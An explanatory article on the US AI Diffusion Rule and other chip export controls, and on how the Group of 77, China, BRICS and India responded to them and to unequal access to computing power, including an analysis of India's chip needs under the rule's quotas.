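# Global South governments on AI chip export controls and unequal access to computing power

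## The US chip controls and the UN promises of inclusive AI

Export controls on AI chips are national rules that forbid, or require a licence for, the sale abroad of the specialised processors used to run artificial intelligence. The United States has applied them since October 2022, at first to China. In January 2025 it set quotas for most countries, but it dropped them in May before they took effect. Governments in the Global South, a loose name for developing countries, have discussed both the controls and their own lack of computing power at the UN, in the G20 group of large economies and in BRICS, the bloc that grew out of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The two subjects overlap only partly, because a country can be short of chips for lack of money or electricity even when no export rule stands in its way.

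### Why chips, and why Washington

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model's output fits its training data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can run in parallel on AI chips, also called GPUs. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes chips too. People in the field call this processing power compute and often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

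Very few firms can supply the computing power for AI. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, listed the steps in the supply chain where one company holds at least 80% of the world market. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print their circuits.

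Only the first of those companies is American, but US law also covers the others' products. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with US technology or software counts as a US-controlled item. The US government can therefore require a licence for a sale between two foreign companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency of the US Commerce Department, first restricted AI chips on a large scale in October 2022, when it required licences for sales of the most capable ones to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more chips and several dozen other countries, partly to stop goods from reaching China through them. Exporters could still ordinarily ship to India, Brazil or South Africa without a licence. The Commerce Department ended that, on paper, with an interim final rule, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department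 of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes as an addition to "a long series" of such restrictions.

### The diffusion rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule reversed the default by requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, unless an exception applied. How easily a buyer could get an exception or a licence depended on its country. The legal text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, sorts countries into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers.

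Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. Companies based in Tier 1 could buy AI chips for use there almost freely. No Tier 1 member belonged to the Group of 77, the UN negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries.

Tier 3 covered China, Russia and about two dozen other places under US arms embargoes or similar restrictions. The bureau would refuse licences for them by default. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists eight African states in this tier: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe.

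The bureau put all remaining countries in Tier 2, so a place in it implied no particular accusation. The tier included India, which later bargained with Washington for better access, as well as Brazil, South Africa and the rest of Africa. It also included Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, so the tiers did not neatly separate rich countries from poor ones.

Buyers in Tier 2 could get chips in several ways, each with its own limit. The bureau set most of the limits in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and the chip counts below are the TPP limits divided by that figure.

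| Route | Who could use it | Limit in the rule | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any one buyer outside Tier 3 | 26.9 million TPP per calendar year | About 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences | All other buyers in one Tier 2 country, together | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | About 50,000 in total |
| National authorisation | One approved company in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
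| Universal authorisation | Approved companies based in Tier 1 | 25% of the company's AI compute outside Tier 1, and 7% in any one country there | Depends on the company |

The small-order exemption suited universities, hospitals and young companies. Nobody had to apply for a licence, but the buyer signed a statement about its purchases and the seller notified the bureau. These orders did not count towards a country's limit, which covered only licensed chips.

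The text clearly set the country limit of 50,000 chips as a cumulative total for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Press accounts have often confused this period, and some called the limit an annual allowance. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the total, and only the small-order limit renewed every year. Once a country reached its total, the bureau would follow a policy of denying further applications. A government that gave Washington assurances could have its allowance raised by up to 100%, to about 100,000 chips, but the list of such governments was empty at publication. Elon Musk's company xAI had put about that many H100s into a single cluster in 2024.

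On its own, the country limit would have kept a Tier 2 country well behind the leading developers. But chips going to authorised companies would not have counted against it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A single Indian or Brazilian company with national authorisation could in principle have held more than six times its country's ordinary allowance by 2027.

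Companies that took that route had to accept US supervision. An applicant had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its own sensitive cloud data, show that it did not depend on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment, disclose Chinese investment above a small threshold, and report its customers. Its government also needed an arrangement with Washington, and the company could lose its status if either side cancelled that arrangement. However many chips the route allowed, these conditions were a serious limitation for a state that wanted sovereign AI, meaning capacity that no foreign government can withdraw.

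Universal authorisation was meant for the large cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. An approved company could build in many countries without a licence for each shipment, but only within geographic limits, and a US company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute at home. An American cloud firm with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed no more than 250,000 outside Tier 1, with no more than 70,000 in any single country there. To place all 250,000, the firm would have had to use at least four countries, and the firm rather than the countries would have chosen which.

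The bureau also restricted what authorised companies could do with the hardware. Without special permission, they could not train the most powerful closed models outside Tier 1 or for customers based outside it, and the bureau would by default refuse licences to send such models' weights to companies from other countries. Companies could still legally offer a finished model to users abroad, or adapt one if the extra training came to no more than a quarter of the original training. A developer in Nairobi could still have used an American model through an online interface, but could not have rented the computing power to build a rival to it.

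### Washington's reasons, and the repeal

In the rule's preamble, the bureau justified the controls on security grounds, relying on US intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It wanted to prevent what its questions and answers call the "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters". Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the purpose was to make sure that the technology "stays out of the hands of our foreign adversaries", in a statement quoted in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

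Two worries lay behind the quotas. The first was diversion, meaning that chips sent to a third country might be sent on to China or used by a Chinese company in that country. The bureau therefore looked at the buyer's parent company as well as its address, and treated a Chinese subsidiary in Brazil as it would a buyer in Beijing. The second was scale. Even with no Chinese company involved, Washington wanted the largest training clusters and the weights of the best models to stay in the United States and among close allies. In the preamble, the bureau cited a statutory duty to maintain American technological leadership, and also promised economic and social benefits abroad, in health care, education and food, from models "in the hands of validated entities". The risk of diversion can explain why a buyer in India or Kenya should face checks, but a ceiling on buyers who pass them has to be justified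 by the argument about scale.

The Trump administration announced the repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and said a formal notice of rescission and a replacement would follow.

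The US Bureau of Industry and Security kept other chip controls when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists guidance on preventing the diversion of chips, a policy statement on the use of chips to train AI models, and a warning about China's own advanced chips, all issued the same day. In late 2026, exporters still need licences for advanced chips bound for China and other listed destinations, or for companies whose parents are based in the most restricted ones. The bureau also polices Chinese access to chips through data centres elsewhere. With the country quotas gone, India, Brazil, South Africa and most African states can buy chips without a national ceiling, although a data centre there that serves Chinese customers can still face US restrictions.

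### How wide the divide is

The repeal did not itself supply any country with chips. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimated that 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was everywhere else. That 10% includes Japan and all of Europe, so the share of developing countries other than China is even smaller. Owners do not disclose all their clusters, so the exact split is uncertain, but an error large enough to change the overall picture is very unlikely. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

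The diffusion rule cannot have caused this gap, since its quotas never applied. The panel points to the size of the investment and the conditions that attract it, including reliable energy, sites for data centres and legal clarity. It also warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. The panel expects national security concerns to keep limiting access to the most powerful models, but argues that wider access to compute would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". Its members wrote in a personal capacity, and their views do not commit any government.

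### What states promised at the UN

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. The United States sponsored the draft with more than fifty other countries, including Brazil and South Africa. States resolved to bridge the AI divide and called for helping developing countries gain "inclusive and equitable access" to the technology's benefits, including the ability to "harness data and compute resources".

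Resolution 78/311, a Chinese text that the United States supported, followed in July, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), states agreed that all of them should enjoy "equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI, and called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The resolution does not mention compute or chips, and the phrase about the business environment is the closest it comes to a complaint about trade restrictions.

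In September 2024 world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a set of shared aims for digital technology. Paragraph 60 encourages partnerships that increase access to resources such as "open training data and compute" (*Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, on the website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency).

None of these three texts is legally binding, and none mentions export controls. Both resolutions refer to transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of the technology decline. Both also cover only non-military AI, while Washington defends its controls largely on military and security grounds. The United States could therefore support 78/311 in July 2024 and publish worldwide chip quotas six months later without breaking a rule it had accepted. It would be much harder for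 Washington to argue that the quotas fitted the spirit of "equal opportunities".

Governments that use the same vocabulary may be attacking the controls or asking for aid. Four details help to tell which: whether a government names the United States, refers only to "certain countries", or names nobody; whether it mentions chips or export controls, or only technology in general; whether it calls the restriction itself wrong or only regrets the gap; and whether it wants an end to the controls, better treatment under them, or money and machines of its own.

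## The Group of 77's objection to technology restrictions, and China's

The Group of 77 (G77) dates from 1964 and had 135 members in January 2024, according to *Third South Summit Calls for International Financial Architecture Reform*, from the Canadian research institute IISD. A different country chairs the group each year, and its diplomats deliver the bloc's statements. China does not consider itself a member but joins in the statements, which are issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". China is also the main target of the US chip controls, so readers could easily take the bloc's complaints about technology restrictions to be Beijing's.

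### The case against restrictions

The G77 made its fullest case in the *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023), which heads of state and government adopted in Cuba that September. Four of its 47 paragraphs bear on chip controls, though none mentions chips. In paragraph 8 the leaders rejected laws "with extraterritorial impact" and all coercive economic measures against developing countries, which they said severely hold back science and technology. In paragraph 10 they rejected "technological monopolies" and wrote that states dominant in information technology should not use it for the "containment and suppression" of other states' development. In paragraph 39 they proposed an international framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies and "end discriminatory restrictions". They went furthest in paragraph 33, writing that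 "no restrictions should be imposed on developing countries' access" to information and communication equipment, materials and technology.

Read literally, paragraph 33 would rule out every US chip control since 2022, because an AI chip is information technology equipment and China calls itself a developing country.

The Group of 77's objection rests on a serious argument. Poor countries need advanced technology to develop, and only a few states and companies can supply it. When a supplier state withholds it unilaterally, that state decides other countries' prospects without giving them a say. The complaint about extraterritorial laws closely matches how the chip controls work, because the foreign direct product rule applies to sales between two foreign companies. The controls can also restrict buyers who have done nothing wrong, as the Tier 2 quotas would have done.

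The argument is weaker where it relies on coercion. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the UN term for economic pressure, such as sanctions, that states apply without Security Council authority. Such pressure normally comes with a demand, but Washington's main purpose in refusing chips to China is to deny it a capability, whatever policy China adopts. The quotas for Tier 2 countries look more like coercion in the ordinary sense, because countries had to meet demands, such as avoiding dependence on advanced Chinese hardware, to get a larger supply.

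The Havana text also has no exception for security. The same chips can run a hospital's diagnostic model or help design a weapon, and the leaders did not address what a supplier may do when it suspects that a buyer will pass chips on to an army under embargo. Even with free trade, most members would not have obtained many chips. The leaders evidently knew this, because in paragraph 32 they also urged developed countries to provide technology transfer, training and "new, additional, and predictable resources".

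### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

The bloc had already made this complaint about AI before the Havana summit. In May 2023 a Cuban diplomat delivered the G77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023) at a UN consultation on AI and the future Global Digital Compact. He asked states to consider a technology framework that included preferential access and "ending discriminatory restrictions". Leaders used almost the same words in paragraph 39 four months later. Most of his speech covered other topics, mainly internet connections, training and knowledge sharing.

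By December 2023 the G77's tone had softened, although Cuba still chaired the group. States were then preparing the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement to which they later attached the Compact. The G77's leaders had rejected technological monopolies outright in Havana, but in the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), the Cuban delegation asked states to recognise that such monopolies "could hinder" development. The delegation was sharpest on technology transfer, calling the "excessive and negative caveating" in the draft unacceptable.

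Uganda took over as chair of the G77 in January 2024 and hosted a summit in Kampala. In the *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024), leaders repeated the Havana paragraph on monopolies and containment word for word. They also renewed their rejection of coercive measures, but this time said the measures harmed "freedom of trade and investment" rather than science and technology. They still wanted to end discriminatory restrictions, but their chapter on technology omitted the flat statement in paragraph 33.

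The Kampala leaders called on the United States by name to end its embargo on Cuba. Since the bloc was willing to criticise Washington by name when its members agreed on the complaint, diplomatic caution alone cannot explain why it never did so over chips.

The G77's other 2024 texts add little. In February the group asked for "full and equal participation of all countries" in decisions about AI governance. In September its foreign ministers' *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) reaffirmed that coercive economic measures do not contribute to development, which is milder than demanding their immediate elimination. That statement appears in the first 44 paragraphs, which do not mention chips or the United States.

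In 2025, when Iraq chaired the G77, the bloc's main AI speeches no longer included the objection. Iraq delivered the G77's statement on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, companies and civil society. It thanked Kenya for representing the bloc through eight months of negotiation and put capacity-building "first and foremost" among its priorities. Iraq did not mention restrictions, although the negotiations had roughly spanned the life of the diffusion rule. At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September, the G77 asked for training, affordable finance and technology transfer. The bloc came closer to the subject in its submission to a 20-year review of the UN's information society summits, which, according to CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, raised the concentration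 of technological power in a few companies and countries and the shortage of finance.

The G77 returned to the subject in 2026, under Uruguay's chairmanship. Its statement of 13 January was still about finance, training and technology transfer. In the group's statement of 8 April, Uruguay's delegation suggested that the Dialogue discuss how unilateral coercive measures affect developing countries' ability to build and benefit from AI. The suggestion took up half a sentence in a long list that also included the environmental impact of data centres, travel support and interpretation.

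A month later, in the G77's statement of 8 May 2026, Uruguay's delegation said that measures restricting technology flows "risk widening the AI divide and must be carefully examined". It asked for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to computing resources and complained that a few countries and companies, "mainly from the North", control computing power. But the G77 did not mention restrictions in its statement at the first full meeting of the Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. It instead listed computing capacity among the gaps to close and asked for voluntary financing to help close them.

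| Text and chair | State named | What restrictions it mentions | View of them | What the bloc wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G77, May 2023, Cuba | None | Restrictions on advanced technologies | Discriminatory | An end to them, and preferential access |
| G77, September 2023, Cuba | None | Coercive measures, limits on IT equipment | Wrong | An end to them, plus finance and technology |
| G77, December 2023, Cuba | None | Monopolies and "unfair practices" | Possibly harmful | Technology on favourable terms, training |
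| G77, January 2024, Uganda | United States, over Cuba | Coercive measures, technology restrictions | Wrong | An end to them, plus preferential access |
| G77, August 2025, Iraq | None | None | None | Capacity-building, a voice in AI governance |
| G77, September 2025, Iraq | None | None | None | Training, finance, technology transfer |
| G77, April 2026, Uruguay | None | Unilateral coercive measures | A topic for discussion | Discussion, plus finance for AI capacity |
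| G77, May 2026, Uruguay | None, only "the North" | Limits on technology flows | Risky, in need of scrutiny | Access to compute, technology, finance |
| G77, July 2026, Uruguay | None | None | None | Finance, training, technology transfer |

The bloc does not mention chips or export controls in the technology passages of these nine texts. It requests finance, training and technology much more consistently than it objects to restrictions.

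Which country chairs the group seems to matter, since Cuba has been under a US embargo for more than sixty years and hosted the summit with the strongest text. But the wording also changed within Cuba's year and within Uruguay's. The occasion probably explains much of this variation. Leaders can write what they like at their own summit, while delegates in a UN negotiation need a text that rich countries will accept. In its August speech, Iraq was welcoming a resolution that the bloc had just agreed to support. Many members also buy American technology. India was seeking better access for itself from Washington and may have seen little use in a joint condemnation.

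### China's wording and the BRICS statement

President Xi Jinping announced China's proposals for AI governance in October 2023, the same month Washington widened its chip controls. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". China named no country, but its reference to the supply chain ties the complaint to chips more closely than anything the G77 has written. China's ambassador put the text on the UN record with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the Initiative as partly a way to protect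 China's own access to AI.

China used milder language in July 2025. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) does not mention monopolies or coercive measures. In the plan, China called for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and offered to help the Global South with data centres and computing power. It also asked for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which concedes that a state may withhold sensitive ones. The United States defends its chip controls on that ground, though the two governments would disagree about what is sensitive.

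Premier Li Qiang was more direct when he presented the plan in Shanghai. He named an insufficient supply of AI chips as a bottleneck, according to the news report *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*. Few other leaders have explicitly connected global AI governance with chips, and the controls affected China more than any other country.

The BRICS leaders had met earlier that month in Brazil. Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, argues in *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) that their AI statement followed Beijing's lead. The leaders affirmed, as China had, that all countries have a right to develop and use AI. They also wanted to "avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains", which is close to the Chinese sentence about barriers and the supply chain, but without the accusation.

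The BRICS leaders did not mention unilateral coercive measures, technological monopolies, the United States or chips. Russia and Iran, both under heavy US sanctions, belong to BRICS, so the omission was probably a deliberate compromise. The leaders' closest reference to chips was a call for cooperation to "facilitate access to AI technology and critical components". They also accepted that countries would promote access to AI in line with their own "security considerations".

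Much of the Group of 77's statement has no counterpart in China's Initiative, including the passages on fair pay for copyright holders, decent work and competition between companies. The themes Trivium China picks out, such as equitable and safe development under UN oversight, are general enough to fit many AI declarations. The US-sponsored General Assembly resolution of March 2024, for example, was also about safe AI and fairer access to it. The overlap on supply chains is better evidence of Chinese influence, but it covers one sentence of a long statement.

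### Whether the bloc repeats China's argument

Chinese phrasing appears in the G77's texts. In Havana and Kampala, leaders endorsed "win-win" cooperation, "joint contributions and shared benefits" and a "community of shared future for humankind". These are stock phrases of Chinese diplomacy, and versions of the last two recur in China's Initiative. Xi also described Western policy towards China as "containment and suppression" in March 2023. The bloc's complaint in May 2026 that computing power is concentrated in "the North" leaves out China, which has the second-largest share after the United States.

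The Group of 77 probably did not simply copy China, because the Havana Declaration came a month before China's Initiative, and the request to end discriminatory restrictions came five months before it. China may still have had influence, since it took part in the Havana summit and could have pressed for its wording there. China also borrowed phrases from the Group, or at least both used the same stock phrases. The Havana leaders called for an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" for technology. Ten months later the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that applied the same four adjectives to a "business environment".

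The objection to coercive measures is also much older than the dispute over chips. The General Assembly has adopted resolutions against economic coercion of developing countries since the 1980s, and the Kampala leaders welcomed the latest of these. Since 1992 the Assembly has also repeatedly called for an end to the US embargo on Cuba. When the Havana leaders met, the main US rules on AI chips were still aimed at China. A ban on restrictions would clearly have been useful to the Cuban hosts even if no one at the meeting had been thinking about chips.

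China and the G77 also want different things. China mainly objects to being stopped from buying what it could pay for, while the G77 wants access on better terms than the market offers, with money and expertise from developed countries. If Washington lifted every chip control, China would have most of what it asks for on this subject, but most G77 members would still lack the funds and electricity to run a large data centre.

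The timing of the complaints fits this difference. The G77's strongest text came before Washington widened its chip rules in October 2023, and the bloc's main AI speeches in 2025, the year of the global quotas, contain no objection. If the bloc had been campaigning on China's behalf, its language should have hardened as the US rules spread. On this evidence, the G77 shares some vocabulary with China and the general principle that powerful states should not restrict technology on their own authority, but it has not adopted China's specific case against the chip controls.

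### China's new organisation and Pakistan's warning

China's practical offer has drawn some of these countries closer. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. These include Ethiopia (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*) and Oman (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*). China, Russia, Belarus and Serbia are not usually counted as developing-country members of the G77, so at most 25 founders belong to the bloc, fewer than one in five of its members.

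Signing the agreement on a global AI organization is weak evidence that a government shares China's view of export controls. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists the aims as international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, and none of them concerns restrictions. A poor country could reasonably join for the training and equipment. The day after the signing, Chinese ministries published a cooperation plan that includes better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

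Pakistan, another founder, has come closer to China's language than most. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly" (quoted in The Express Tribune, *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI*, 2025). A year later its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, call this a middle position because Dar also took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI.

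Dar was talking about proposals to slow the development of the most advanced models, not about chips. He worried that a few countries would set the pace while restrictions held the others back, so that a safety agenda became "a strategy of technological exclusion", as Geo News paraphrased him in *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). His argument could easily apply to chip quotas, which Washington also justified partly by the dangers of advanced models, but he did not apply it to them.

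Other governments that spoke at the UN that month mostly asked for help or a say in the rules. In the excerpts Jahangir and Hendrix collected, Bangladesh's prime minister called for technology transfer and affordable access. The diffusion rule had placed the Democratic Republic of Congo in its most restricted tier. The Congolese prime minister backed a fund for AI capacity and pointed to the cobalt her country supplies.

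## India: negotiating with Washington for access to chips

India endorsed the G77 and BRICS texts, but it raised its own concerns about the chip controls directly with Washington. That approach had worked before. According to Carnegie India (2024), the share of US exports to India that needed a licence fell from 25% to 0.1% between 1999 and 2008. In 2018 Washington gave India a status that lets exporters ship many sensitive goods without individual licences, but companies used it for only about $7.7 million of goods in 2022.

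Since 2022 the two governments have also had a dedicated channel, the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which their national security advisers ran. *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri, 2024) says it changed how US officials deal with export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's adviser, met his counterpart Ajit Doval in New Delhi on 6 January 2025 (White House, *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with National Security Advisor*, 2025). A week later the Biden administration put India in Tier 2.

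### What officials said, and what others said

The first official reactions were anonymous. On 16 January, sources told an Indian news agency that the commerce and electronics ministries were "evaluating the impact" of the rule, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export*. Another unnamed official said it was "not an immediate crisis" and that India would raise it through iCET, according to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India’s AI Mission?*.

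Abhishek Singh, who headed the IndiaAI Mission, was more open. The mission is a government programme worth about $1.25 billion that subsidises computing power for researchers and start-ups. The headline of Telecomlive's interview with him, *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*, is the clearest on-record sign that India was asking for a change. Easing the curbs is a narrower request than the G77's demand to end discriminatory restrictions.

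More senior figures avoided the subject in public. On 7 February 2025 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, answered a parliamentary question about AI hardware with detailed figures on chips and rental prices. His reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), does not mention the US limit, though the question had not asked about it. The same day Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri briefed reporters on Prime Minister Modi's coming trips to an AI summit in Paris and to Washington. He said India wanted "equitable access to AI technology" from the Paris summit. He listed trade, investment, energy and defence as topics for Washington but did not bring up the chip curbs, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary on Prime Minister’s overseas visit* (2025).

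Industry complained more openly. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little short-term harm but thought uncertainty over licences could hold back large projects. He also said someone had already formally raised the issue with the electronics ministry, according to India SEA Trade News.

On 13 February Modi and President Trump launched a technology initiative called TRUST. They promised a joint roadmap for speeding up AI infrastructure, including by building more American-made capacity in India. The quotas, still due to apply in May, conflicted with that goal. Officials from both countries discussed the conflict with companies, lawyers and researchers on 10 April, according to *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025).

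Participants in the meeting generally supported the rule's aims of stopping chip smuggling and keeping adversaries from training models abroad. They wanted Washington to simplify the paperwork and set limits according to a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. The group was mixed and did not speak for the Indian government, but its approach fits the official one, since a test of friendliness would help India without helping China.

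After Vice President JD Vance visited India that spring, The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap* (2025) cited unnamed insiders who said New Delhi was considering new talks on the limit. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule in May. India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* reported that Indian cloud companies were relieved. Ministers seem to have said little about the repeal itself. *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, from the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru, suggests that Vaishnaw's talk of an Indian-designed GPU by 2029 was a response to American attempts at control.

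### Whether the quotas would have hurt

The IndiaAI Mission first sought 10,000 chips, a fifth of the roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents that the rule would have allowed India under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027. By February 2025 private bidders had offered the mission 18,693 chips and had already installed 14,461 of them, leaving about 4,200 to import. Most of the installed chips had probably arrived before 2025, in which case they would not have counted towards the limit.

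The bidders could also have used the exemption for small orders. Each of the ten firms that qualified for the final stage of bidding could have imported about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Together they could have imported about 17,000 a year without using any of the national allowance. The Takshashila Institution reasonably concluded that India could have obtained all the chips it wanted for the next few years.

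An executive at a US chip company disagreed, arguing at the April meeting that India would soon exceed the limit because demand was rising for newer chips, and about 17,000 of those would exhaust it. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured the limit in total performance, so chips about three times as powerful as an H100 would have used it up about three times as fast. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (Sahu and Rao, 2025) makes a similar calculation for Nvidia's B200, which it treats as equivalent to about 2.2 H100s.

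The 17,000 newer chips would do as much computing as 50,000 H100s. The limit would have become a problem only if India needed more computing power than it allowed, and the mission's later figures suggest that India would have. In March 2026 a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that the shared pool had reached 38,231 chips (Lokmat Times, 2026). *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100,000* reports that the mission's head expects to need more than 100,000 for the next phase. The table compares these figures with the limit, and its last two rows exclude the 14,461 early chips.

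| IndiaAI Mission chips | Number | Share of the limit if each equals one H100 | Share if 17,000 exhaust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | 10,000 | 20% | 59% |
| Pool in March 2026, less early chips | 23,770 | 48% | 140% |
| Expected need, less early chips | 85,539 | 171% | 503% |

The pool mixes older and newer hardware, and some of it could have been imported in small orders, so the true share for 2026 is probably closer to 48% than to 140%. The public programme could likely have stayed within the quota until then, but the next phase could not have, at least under ordinary licences.

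Private plans are much larger. Reliance Industries, India's biggest conglomerate, had been planning a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia in Gujarat. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and if the rest of the server and the cooling double that, a gigawatt could run roughly 700,000 of them. That is fourteen times the country limit, and more than twice what a single company with national authorisation could have held by 2027. In February 2026 Reliance and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion for AI and data infrastructure over seven years, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Much of the pledged spending would fall after 2027, but companies building on this scale would have needed US authorisation and would have had to accept the supervision that came with it.

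The executive also complained about the 7% limit on the share of its AI computing power that an American cloud company could place in any one Tier 2 country. India has about a sixth of the world's people, and several of these companies already had large operations there. Indian developers who rent from Amazon or Microsoft could have run short of computing power even if India had imported few chips. The Takshashila Institution also feared that multinational firms would move engineering work, and with it talent and investment, to Tier 1 countries.

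So the rule posed little immediate danger to the government's programme but would have constrained India's larger ambitions by about 2027. India also faces limits of its own making. *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* reports that a parliamentary committee noted a 50% cut in the IndiaAI Mission's funds for 2026–27. In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics ministry, was asked in December 2025 about India's biggest challenge in AI. He did not blame export controls, but said that India had to build computing capacity quickly and needed more usable Indian data.

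### Pax Silica and the American assurances

After the goodwill of February 2025, US tariffs on Indian goods rose to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil, before an interim trade deal in February 2026 cut them to 18%. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told reporters that America had also agreed to supply technology products, and gave Nvidia chips as his first example. *India to get AI chips; agri and dairy interests safeguarded* (Nagpal, 2026) quotes him calling this "a big win for India". Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) points out that the deal did not change export rules. Since the quotas were already gone, it is hard to say what the chip commitment added beyond a political signal.

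Two weeks later India joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build supply chains for chips, minerals and AI that rely less on China. Krishnan signed the declaration on 20 February with the US ambassador and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, according to Punjab Outlook's *United States and India Sign Pax Silica Declaration*. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel were already members. India's decision to join was not a complete surprise, but Bhandari (2026) writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that few had expected it so soon.

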